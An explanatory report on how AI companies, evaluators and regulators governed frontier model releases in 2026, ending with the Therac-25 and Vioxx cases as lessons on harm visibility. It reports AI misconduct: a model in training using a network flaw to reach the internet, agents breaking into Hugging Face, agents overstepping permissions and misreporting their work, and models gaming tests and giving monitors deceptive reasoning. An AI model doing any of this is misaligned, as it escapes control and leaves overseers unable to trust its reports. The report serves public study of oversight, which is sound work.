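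Anthropic has strengthened other parts of the policy. According to its log of policy changes, it expanded the channels through which staff can report breaches and created a way to ask informally whether something might be one. These rules also cover retaliation. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission rather than its shareholders, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the choice of reviewers. The company also clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that is appropriate, even if the policy does not require it.

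As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's new policy lets the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust each block big advances in capability. That is more power than OpenAI's safety advisers have. But Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and it published four versions between late February and late May 2026. Mowshowitz advises readers to treat the policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

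| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises? | The Safety Advisory Group | Staff, through Risk Reports, with outside reviewers in some cases |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate | For big advances in capability, the chief science officer, chief executive, board and trust all have a say |
| Who can overrule the chief executive? | The board | The board and the trust, for those advances |
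| How can staff report a breach? | Through the company's policy on raising concerns | Through several channels, including informal questions |
| Can the company change the rule? | Yes, by the same procedure as a release decision | Yes, at any time |

According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar framework within months of Anthropic's first policy. GovAI counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists features that such policies tend to share, including conditions for halting development, some form of internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updates. The details differ by company.

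### GPT-6 Astra: slowed, then released

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Under the framework, a model is Critical in this area if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do either, but its preliminary test results were strong enough that it said it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It therefore paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. In the Challenger launch decision, by contrast, the lack of proof of danger had counted in favour of going ahead.

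OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones to look for dangerous behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the stricter requirements had caused significant costs and delays. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

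OpenAI also expanded the automatic monitoring of its models and set a deadline for responding to serious alerts. If a monitor reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the responsible staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, and it applies many times a day rather than once before a release.

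It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own framework. Under the 2025 text, it must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified any when it wrote this. It expected to update the framework before a model reached that level, but Astra came before the update. In August, OpenAI introduced stricter requirements and let work resume wherever staff met them. This could be read generously as specifying the missing standard a little late. However, not all work stopped, since some Astra training and testing already met the requirements and continued. OpenAI could answer that Astra was only possibly Critical at that point.

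In September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that it would soon release the model broadly. Only trusted testers would get the model's strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. The Critical rating, the highest in OpenAI's framework, had therefore delayed and limited the release but not prevented it.

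TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision. The framework gives the final say to chief executive Sam Altman or a delegate. Altman publicly defended the slowdown, writing that "we always said we would take action" if models became capable faster than OpenAI could make them safe. None of this shows whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the slowdown or whether staff had asked for it.

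Staff may have influenced OpenAI's decision to pause even without a formal objection. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Several senior safety staff had already gone. Freedman is an outsider making an informed guess, but it is plausible because a researcher who resigns may be hard to replace and may join a competitor, whereas a company can overrule an adviser without immediate consequences.

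Anthropic, by contrast, argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described in a 186-page report it published a few days before OpenAI's announcement of 18 August. It later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any security incidents.

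### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for reporting to them what it had done. These are alignment problems, cases where a model does not do what people intend. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes Jain on a trade-off between staying within limits and avoiding "laziness".

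OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though it was less lazy than earlier models, which would have made it more useful to customers. If an AI agent is asked to copy some files but lacks permission to open the folder, a lazy agent gives up at once, even if the user has left the right password in the instructions. An overeager agent searches the computer for somebody else's password, then reports only that it has copied the files.

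Jain spoke for OpenAI about a model that had failed to meet a company standard. Safety staff may have had to fight for the decision to halt the rollout, or everyone who saw the results may have agreed. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, was one of several researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He welcomed the decision but wanted a way to find out how OpenAI had made it, and independent oversight so that such choices don't depend on a voluntary process.

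Another of them, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's in London, thought it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is fair in principle. But Baronchelli conceded that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm, whereas a carmaker could normally say how often the brakes failed.

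OpenAI had another reason to be cautious that month. IT Home, a Chinese technology site, reported that on 20 September a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to get limited access to the internet, and that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. Jain's statement did not mention this incident, so it may have been unrelated to GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

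OpenAI set up its preparedness team in 2023 to judge whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW that "we have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that research leaders for each kind of risk now reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

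Despite the denial, both sides agree that senior people in existing teams are now responsible for biological and cyber risks, and that Dylan Scandinaro, who had run preparedness for about five months, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves. They disagree mostly about whether the remaining arrangement is still a team.

When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, the job included setting risk thresholds and deciding when a model needed more safeguards or a restricted release (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The head of preparedness is also one of the officials who can propose changes to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

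TNW gives a reasonable argument for spreading safety work across teams. Warnings filed with a central safety team can be ignored, while an expert who sits with the engineers can see a problem early and get it fixed. The danger is that these experts now work in teams trying to finish a product, much as NASA's safety staff depended on the programmes they monitored. But OpenAI's experts report to the head of safety rather than to a product manager, which should give them some protection.

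The slowdown of GPT-6 Astra came about a week after the reported break-up, so OpenAI could still stop work under the new arrangement. TNW proposed another test, which was whether OpenAI would announce its next pause itself or someone else would discover it. The Wall Street Journal was first to report the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI then confirmed and explained it.

### What staff have told reporters

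On 24 November 2026, Axios published a report based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's summary, many employees were asking whether their companies' unreleased models had become too powerful to release. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed.

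The employees worried that because reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, a capable model can learn to cheat on the tests and get around its restrictions. They also worried that models increasingly hide their reasoning. The most advanced internal systems reportedly gave deceptive explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, this weakens the safeguards a release depends on, because OpenAI's monitors read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble.

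Some employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. In response, an Anthropic spokesperson argued that a model isn't safe just because outsiders can't use it, and said Anthropic may delay or withhold a release despite the cost. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow the company's releases.

Anthropic's reply is correct, and it also supports going further than the employees who wanted to keep models internal, because a model can attack another company's computers from inside a laboratory, as OpenAI's did in July. The reply doesn't address the view of the employees who want training to stop.

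Axios spoke to more than two dozen sources from two competing companies, which is a lot for a news report. But a reader can't tell how many employees share these views, or how many of the sources work on safety. The published summaries describe a general worry about models that the companies had not decided to release, so it is too early to know whether managers will overrule the staff who are worried. The summaries don't describe anyone who objected to a particular release and was overruled.

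Other accounts of pressure at OpenAI come from parties with a stake in the dispute. Jan Leike, who led a safety team there until 2024, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favour of shiny products. California, which sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company's internal culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state will have to support that claim with evidence. If that evidence includes internal messages about releases, the public will learn much more about how OpenAI treats objections than it has from anonymous interviews.

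### Are AI companies drifting?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies already show the kind of drift that came before the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters. They take four mechanisms from research on those and other accidents and look for each in AI development.

Production pressure leads managers to see a safety test that might delay a release as an obstacle, because companies compete with each other and the United States competes with China. People who urge caution then have to prove their case. Earlier success also creates false assurance. When a model passes its tests and nothing terrible happens after its release, the company trusts both the model and the tests a little more. It then becomes harder to argue for stricter tests of the next model, even though that model can do more.

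The third is structural secrecy, which Vaughan described at NASA. Safety teams, product teams and executives see different information, and a tester's findings may never reach the person who decides on the release. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight. AI companies write their own safety policies, run their own tests and enforce the results on themselves, which Barkett and colleagues compare to Boeing employees certifying the 737 MAX.

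Boeing is a useful comparison for AI companies, but OceanGate is a closer one. Boeing's representatives were doing a job that the law had given to the FAA, and the FAA could take it back. AI companies have never had a regulator of that kind, so there was less oversight to weaken. They do, however, publish far more about their tests than OceanGate did.

Barkett and colleagues show that conditions at AI companies are consistent with drift, but acknowledge that the same conditions are consistent with organisations learning under difficult circumstances. They also acknowledge that AI companies worry about these dangers more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Even so, they maintain that being aware of a risk does not prevent drift if its structural causes remain.

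They propose a way to tell learning from normalization, which is to look at how companies revise their safety policies. A company that is learning should change its rules when it gets new information about safety, and should tend to tighten them. A company that is drifting should change them in response to competition, and the rules should become more permissive. Applied to the revisions at OpenAI and Anthropic, the test gives a mixed result:

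| Revision | What prompted it | Direction | Fits better with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's conditions for relaxing safeguards, April 2025 | The prospect of less careful rivals | Looser | Normalization |
| Anthropic's new policy, February 2026 | Unclear test results, slow governments, and safeguards it could not build alone | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting | Mostly normalization |
| More powers for Anthropic's trust, April 2026 | No reason given in the policy log | Stricter | Learning, weakly |
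| OpenAI's security and monitoring requirements, August 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results | Stricter | Learning |

Anthropic's February revision is the hardest to classify. Anthropic discovered that its thresholds were too vague to apply, which was new information about safety, and a company that learns this should change its policy. But it could have made the thresholds clearer or more cautious. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* describes the revision as dialling back Anthropic's earlier agreement to pause.

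OpenAI's decisions about the two Astra models are the best evidence against the argument. As O-ring damage got worse, the shuttle's engineers kept raising the amount they would accept. By September 2026, OpenAI could have relaxed its standard in a similar way. GPT-6.1 Astra had only narrowly missed the standard, by Jain's account, and was better than its predecessors in another respect. A company in the late stages of normalization would probably have accepted that result. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it says it paused training despite the competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards.

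A company about to sell shares may also want to look responsible, especially after its models have attacked somebody else's computers. The timing is a more serious problem, because both decisions came within three months of the Hugging Face break-in, and organisations are usually careful after a serious incident. NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years after Challenger, then gradually came to accept foam strikes until it lost Columbia. Organisations get used to risks in quiet periods, so OpenAI's behaviour in the autumn of 2026 is weak evidence of how it will behave after a year without incidents.

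The release of GPT-6 Astra can be read as OpenAI's framework working as intended or as a loosening of its standards. OpenAI found a danger, spent some weeks on safeguards and kept the most dangerous abilities from most users. But in 2025 "Critical" had meant a model so dangerous that OpenAI would halt its development until it had worked out what to do. The first model to get that rating was on its way to the public about a month after OpenAI first suspected that it was Critical. If OpenAI opens the restricted abilities to more people merely because nothing has gone wrong yet, rather than because tests show that its safeguards hold, it will be repeating the O-ring engineers' reasoning.

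Barkett and colleagues recommend that a model advance to each new stage only if there is positive evidence that it is safe, and that the people with the power to halt it be independent of those who want to ship it. OpenAI's new reviews before each stage partly meet the first recommendation. The company has not adopted the second. Its chief executive, who answers for its revenue, also makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

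## Who outside an AI company checks a model before release?

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires an outside body to approve a frontier model before its release. China requires companies to register AI services offered to its public, but officials mainly check for forbidden content. American and European developers usually choose their own outside testers and decide what to do about the results.

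### Where a government can say no

China comes closest to requiring a licence. Since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register. The Cyberspace Administration of China can keep a chatbot off the market by not registering it. The assessment is mostly about what the chatbot says, such as political or discriminatory content, so a model that is good at attacking power grids could still pass. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

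The European Union doesn't license AI models, so a model can go on sale before any official has tested it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can test a model, fine its developer, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

The Act's voluntary code of practice also requires developers who sign it to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. Developers can skip this if the new model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter for some time, because few organisations can do these evaluations.

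California's SB 53 requires AI companies to publish safety documents but not to get permission before releasing a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The legislature originally voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the removal of that rule.

There is no federal licence either. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The companies promised to let an independent outsider check whether their safety controls work. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and the companies will work out standards among themselves. The outsider reports to a committee of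 the company's board. The directors may act on a bad report, but the accord doesn't give anyone else the power to do so.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with Congress would set conditions under which the government could block a model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the conditions looked extremely hard to meet and that the bill would override much of state law, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

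### The testers and their terms

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test models under voluntary agreements with developers, but neither is a regulator. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They gave the companies their findings before the models came out, but the public could read the reports only afterward.

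METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had more access to Anthropic than most outsiders. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In October 2026, Anthropic also began giving six METR employees long-term access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms.

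| | METR's 11-week study | METR's team inside Anthropic | British and American government testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal data, unreleased models' test scores and staff interviews | Company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors. No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Early access to a model |
| Time | Mid-August to late October 2026 | Began in October 2026 | A limited period before release |
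| Who pays? | METR's donors. AI companies supply access and free use of their models | The same | Taxpayers |
| What may they publish? | Their conclusions, but Anthropic can redact anything not already public | Their findings, with narrow redactions that METR can publicly question | The 2024 reports came out after release |
| What if the finding is bad? | METR can say so. Anthropic decides what to do | The same | The company decides, though the government can ask it to change its plans |

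Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR's team is in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after its current review, which gives SecureBio a reason to stay on good terms with the company it is reviewing.

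Evaluators can also depend on a developer for money. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from inside, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also says there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic is probably right, because the pollution auditors in Gujarat became far more honest under a system that included central payment.

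### The request to OpenAI

In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to release a model to some users later than others. Such requests can be useful because officials may know about a threat that the company doesn't, and a staggered release gives everyone time to find problems while few people have the model.

Critics objected that informal government discretion is not a standard. A developer can't prepare for a test that officials haven't written down, and officials could treat one company more strictly than another without having to explain why. They could also let a dangerous model through because its developer had friends in government. The FAA can also add special conditions for an unusual aircraft, but it writes them down, so the manufacturer knows what it has to show.

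OpenAI had no legal duty to agree to the request, but a company that sells to the government and hopes for favourable laws may not feel free to refuse.

### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. In March, METR (2026) published a review of the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, after reading the unredacted text. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. Neither review could have affected the release of Claude Opus 4.6, which had been on sale since February.

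The most important disagreement was over Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has a threshold for when AI doubles the pace of the company's progress. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly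 two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold, and said the public report understated the acceleration overall.

Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, but nobody could measure the speed precisely enough to distinguish the two figures. METR's best estimate in October was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. If Anthropic had been required to show that it was below the threshold, or METR that Anthropic was above it, neither could have done so.

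On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. METR's review may have influenced this, but Anthropic was already preparing its own analysis.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on the acceleration of the company's AI R&D. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For example, METR estimated that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Rodriguez points out that most of the reasoning behind this figure is missing from the public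 report.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the evidence was commercially sensitive, and that publishing it could have given competitors "a roadmap" for going faster and so increased the danger METR was worried about.

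Outsiders cannot tell which redactions protected the public and which only protected Anthropic's business. A government could read the evidence without publishing it, and Mowshowitz suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress subpoena the full report.

METR could at least disclose that the redactions mattered. Under earlier terms, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it didn't, and it made no redactions. Readers can't know whether a company with such a veto has ever used it, because a vetoed review isn't published.

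METR's access was also limited. According to its account, quoted by Mowshowitz, the study included about 15 interviews with key staff but excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused to provide relevant information in a few cases. Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting and analysing data for METR, so the study depended partly on the company's honesty. After an earlier pilot review in 2025, METR acknowledged that its methods would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

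There is little sign that METR was lenient with Anthropic. Two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, METR reported that the company had understated a risk. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it needs AI companies to keep giving it access.

### What California makes companies publish

SB 53 relies on publication instead of approval. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish any material change. Whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a report in which it summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and discloses how far outside evaluators were involved.

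The company can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Only the Attorney General can sue for violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

The first prominent complaint came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI released the model without them. If that is true, OpenAI broke the law by not following its framework.

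OpenAI answered that its framework was ambiguously worded, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model was High in cybersecurity and could also work independently for long periods. It had no definitive test of whether a model could work this way, but indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

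OpenAI may have intended this reading all along, but it published the explanation in the safety report released with the model instead of correcting the framework beforehand. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether its own model met it. SB 53 also makes it riskier to publish a precise framework than a vague one, because vague commitments are harder to violate.

### Four levels of audit

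Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to check AI companies' safety claims and to compare the companies' practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence to place in an audit.

At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best auditing that existed in January 2026, and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At the second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the whole company. The third level goes further in the same direction. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. Nobody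 yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

METR's access in its study of Anthropic seems closer to the second level than the first, but the study covered one question. A full second-level audit would also cover matters such as security against theft and how the company makes safety decisions.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues would make them disclose financial ties, standardise their contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and require a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Companies would have to show the full report to their boards and sometimes to regulators, while the public might get a redacted version.

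None of this would let an auditor stop a release. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government buyers will demand audits, which would make refusing one expensive. Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, and would presumably get more work if it succeeded. Their case for deeper access is still convincing, because METR could not have discovered the difference between the two versions of Anthropic's August report by reading only the public one.

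### A licence before training

*Certified Safe* would give a regulator the power to refuse. It adapts the FAA's procedure for certifying a new type of aircraft, and applies to any model whose training will use more computing power than a set amount. A company planning such a model would go through these steps:

1. It applies for a training authorisation. The application describes the model, the timetable, how capable the company expects the model to become during training, and the safety and security measures. The regulator verifies the measures before training starts.
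2. While the regulator monitors the training, it and the company draw up a certification basis, as for an airliner. For each requirement on the list, the company plans an experiment.
3. After training, the company carries out the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card stating the conditions under which the company may release it, along with instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

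One requirement might be that the model must not help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The company might plan a trial in which volunteers with and without the model attempt harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. If the volunteers with the model did much better, the company could not release it until it had added safeguards and repeated the trial. Under a system of audits, the company could publish the same result and still release the model.

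*Certified Safe* points to the excellent safety record of American airlines, though that record leaves out the people who died in 737 MAX crashes abroad. Most of the requirements in an airliner's certification basis come from a published code that grew out of decades of accidents and tests. For a frontier model, the regulator would have to write nearly all the requirements from scratch, as the FAA did for the lithium batteries on the 787.

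### What would an examiner test?

Both proposals need standards that hardly exist. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing and verification is premature given the state of the science. An auditor would be certifying an opinion, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that can be confirmed or refuted, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control.

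*Certified Safe* partly agrees. Two of its three urgent recommendations are to improve the tests and to start specifying what a model must show before release. But even without a complete science of AI risk, an auditor can already check whether a company has followed its own policy, or whether its public report matches its private one. METR has also attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, to see what would get past them. These checks can find a failure, though passing them doesn't prove that a model is safe.

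A model may also behave differently during a test. The software in some Volkswagen diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution until they were over. That software was written to do this, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it was probably being tested. Cotra writes that good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on them.

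An evaluator inside the company can read records of the model's ordinary work, where the model is less likely to treat the situation as a test. An outside examiner who gets the finished model for two weeks has to rely more on artificial situations. More time with the model would help, but would not remove this disadvantage.

The usual argument against compulsory checks is that they delay releases. METR's study took about 11 weeks, and over roughly the same period Anthropic finished training two new models. If every model had to wait for a study of that length, customers would lose some useful work, companies that defend computer networks would get better tools later, and a developer in another country might overtake the one that was waiting. *Certified Safe* also concedes that a threshold based on computing power could cover safe models.

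The delay could be much shorter than 11 weeks if the examiner started during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes. A legal deadline for the regulator would limit it further, but only if the law, unlike the American drug law of 1938, did not treat a missed deadline as approval. For a model that might really help someone kill thousands of people, a delay of a few weeks would be worth it. Even a short delay is harder to justify if the test can't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

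### Models at work before their release

An AI company can put a model to work as soon as it has trained it, whereas an airliner can't carry passengers while it is still being designed. By early November 2026, Anthropic had three unreleased models that were more capable than any available to the public. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training the first in July and the last in September or October. Staff using the best one told METR that they felt about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI.

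According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, about 30,000 AI agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Some of the blocked actions were probably harmless, and the monitor may have missed some harmful ones.

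A check just before public release would come too late for several kinds of harm. Before then, someone could steal the model from the company's computers, or the model could attack another organisation from inside the laboratory, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The model could also help train its successor, so any fault the checkers later found might already have affected the next model.

METR has therefore moved towards checking companies instead of individual releases. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that, for the risk of misaligned models, periodic assessments of this kind were much more promising than assessing one model when it goes public.

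The law has moved slightly in the same direction. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company that finished a model the day after sending a summary could use it internally for almost three months before the next one was due, and SB 53 gives the office no power to stop this.

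## How does the visibility of harm affect who is heeded and what is certified?

Crowds saw the space shuttle Challenger break up in 1986, and a presidential commission explained why a little over four months later. The painkiller Vioxx, sold from 1999 to 2004, may have caused tens of thousands of heart attacks, but almost none of the users who had one could know whether the drug had caused it.

Harm is visible when people notice it quickly, can name the victims and can trace it to its cause. Speed matters because investigators who arrive within days can collect wreckage and records before they disappear and interview witnesses while their memories are fresh. A regulator can also stop the product before it hurts many more people.

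Identifiable victims and their families can sue, and they can talk to reporters and legislators. Relatives of people who died on the 737 MAX, for example, pressed Congress to change certification. But a court must connect the injury to the product, and a regulator needs something specific to prohibit, so neither can do much without a known cause.

### Therac-25: "impossible" overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian government-owned company, built the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with electron or X-ray beams. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstruct what happened from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

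AECL's previous model had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent a dangerous dose. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

In June 1985 a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot sensation" during treatment and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was not possible. The clinic's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have failed to spread its beam. Three days later, AECL's engineers called back and said it could not.

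After a second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a small switch, modified it and told users the machine was now safer. Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents -- Part II* (1993) reports that in December a woman treated in Yakima, Washington, developed stripes of reddened skin, and the hospital went on treating her. When the hospital wrote to AECL, the company answered that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. By then AECL had modified the switch because of the Hamilton overdose, and the patient in Georgia had sued.

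A hospital in Tyler, Texas, got the same answer in March 1986, along with a suggestion that its wiring might be at fault. The hospital found no electrical problem and started using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later another patient received an overdose, and this time the investigation found a software error.

The burns from the Therac-25 appeared soon after treatment, and it was clear which patients had them. AECL could still deny responsibility because nobody could show how the machine had caused the burns. Each clinic had seen one strange injury and believed it was the only one. AECL found it much harder to explain away two overdoses in three weeks at the same hospital.

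The FDA declared the machine defective on 2 May 1986, three weeks after the discovery of the software error but 11 months after the first overdose. Clinics kept using it while AECL and the FDA exchanged drafts of a repair plan. American and Canadian regulators did not ask AECL to tell customers to stop routine treatment until after another overdose, in Yakima in January 1987. AECL later added hardware safeguards.

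A good safeguard can hide a defect from the people who decide whether the next model needs that safeguard. The older Therac-20 had related software faults, but its mechanical locks prevented any injury, so nobody noticed the faults until after the Therac-25 accidents.

### Vioxx: harm that only statistics could reveal

Merck sold Vioxx mainly to people with arthritis, many of them old enough to be at risk of heart attacks anyway. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 patients would have a heart attack in a given year without the drug, and 15 would with it. The five extra heart attacks would look like the other ten. Most doctors would see one case or none, and would have no reason to suspect the painkiller.

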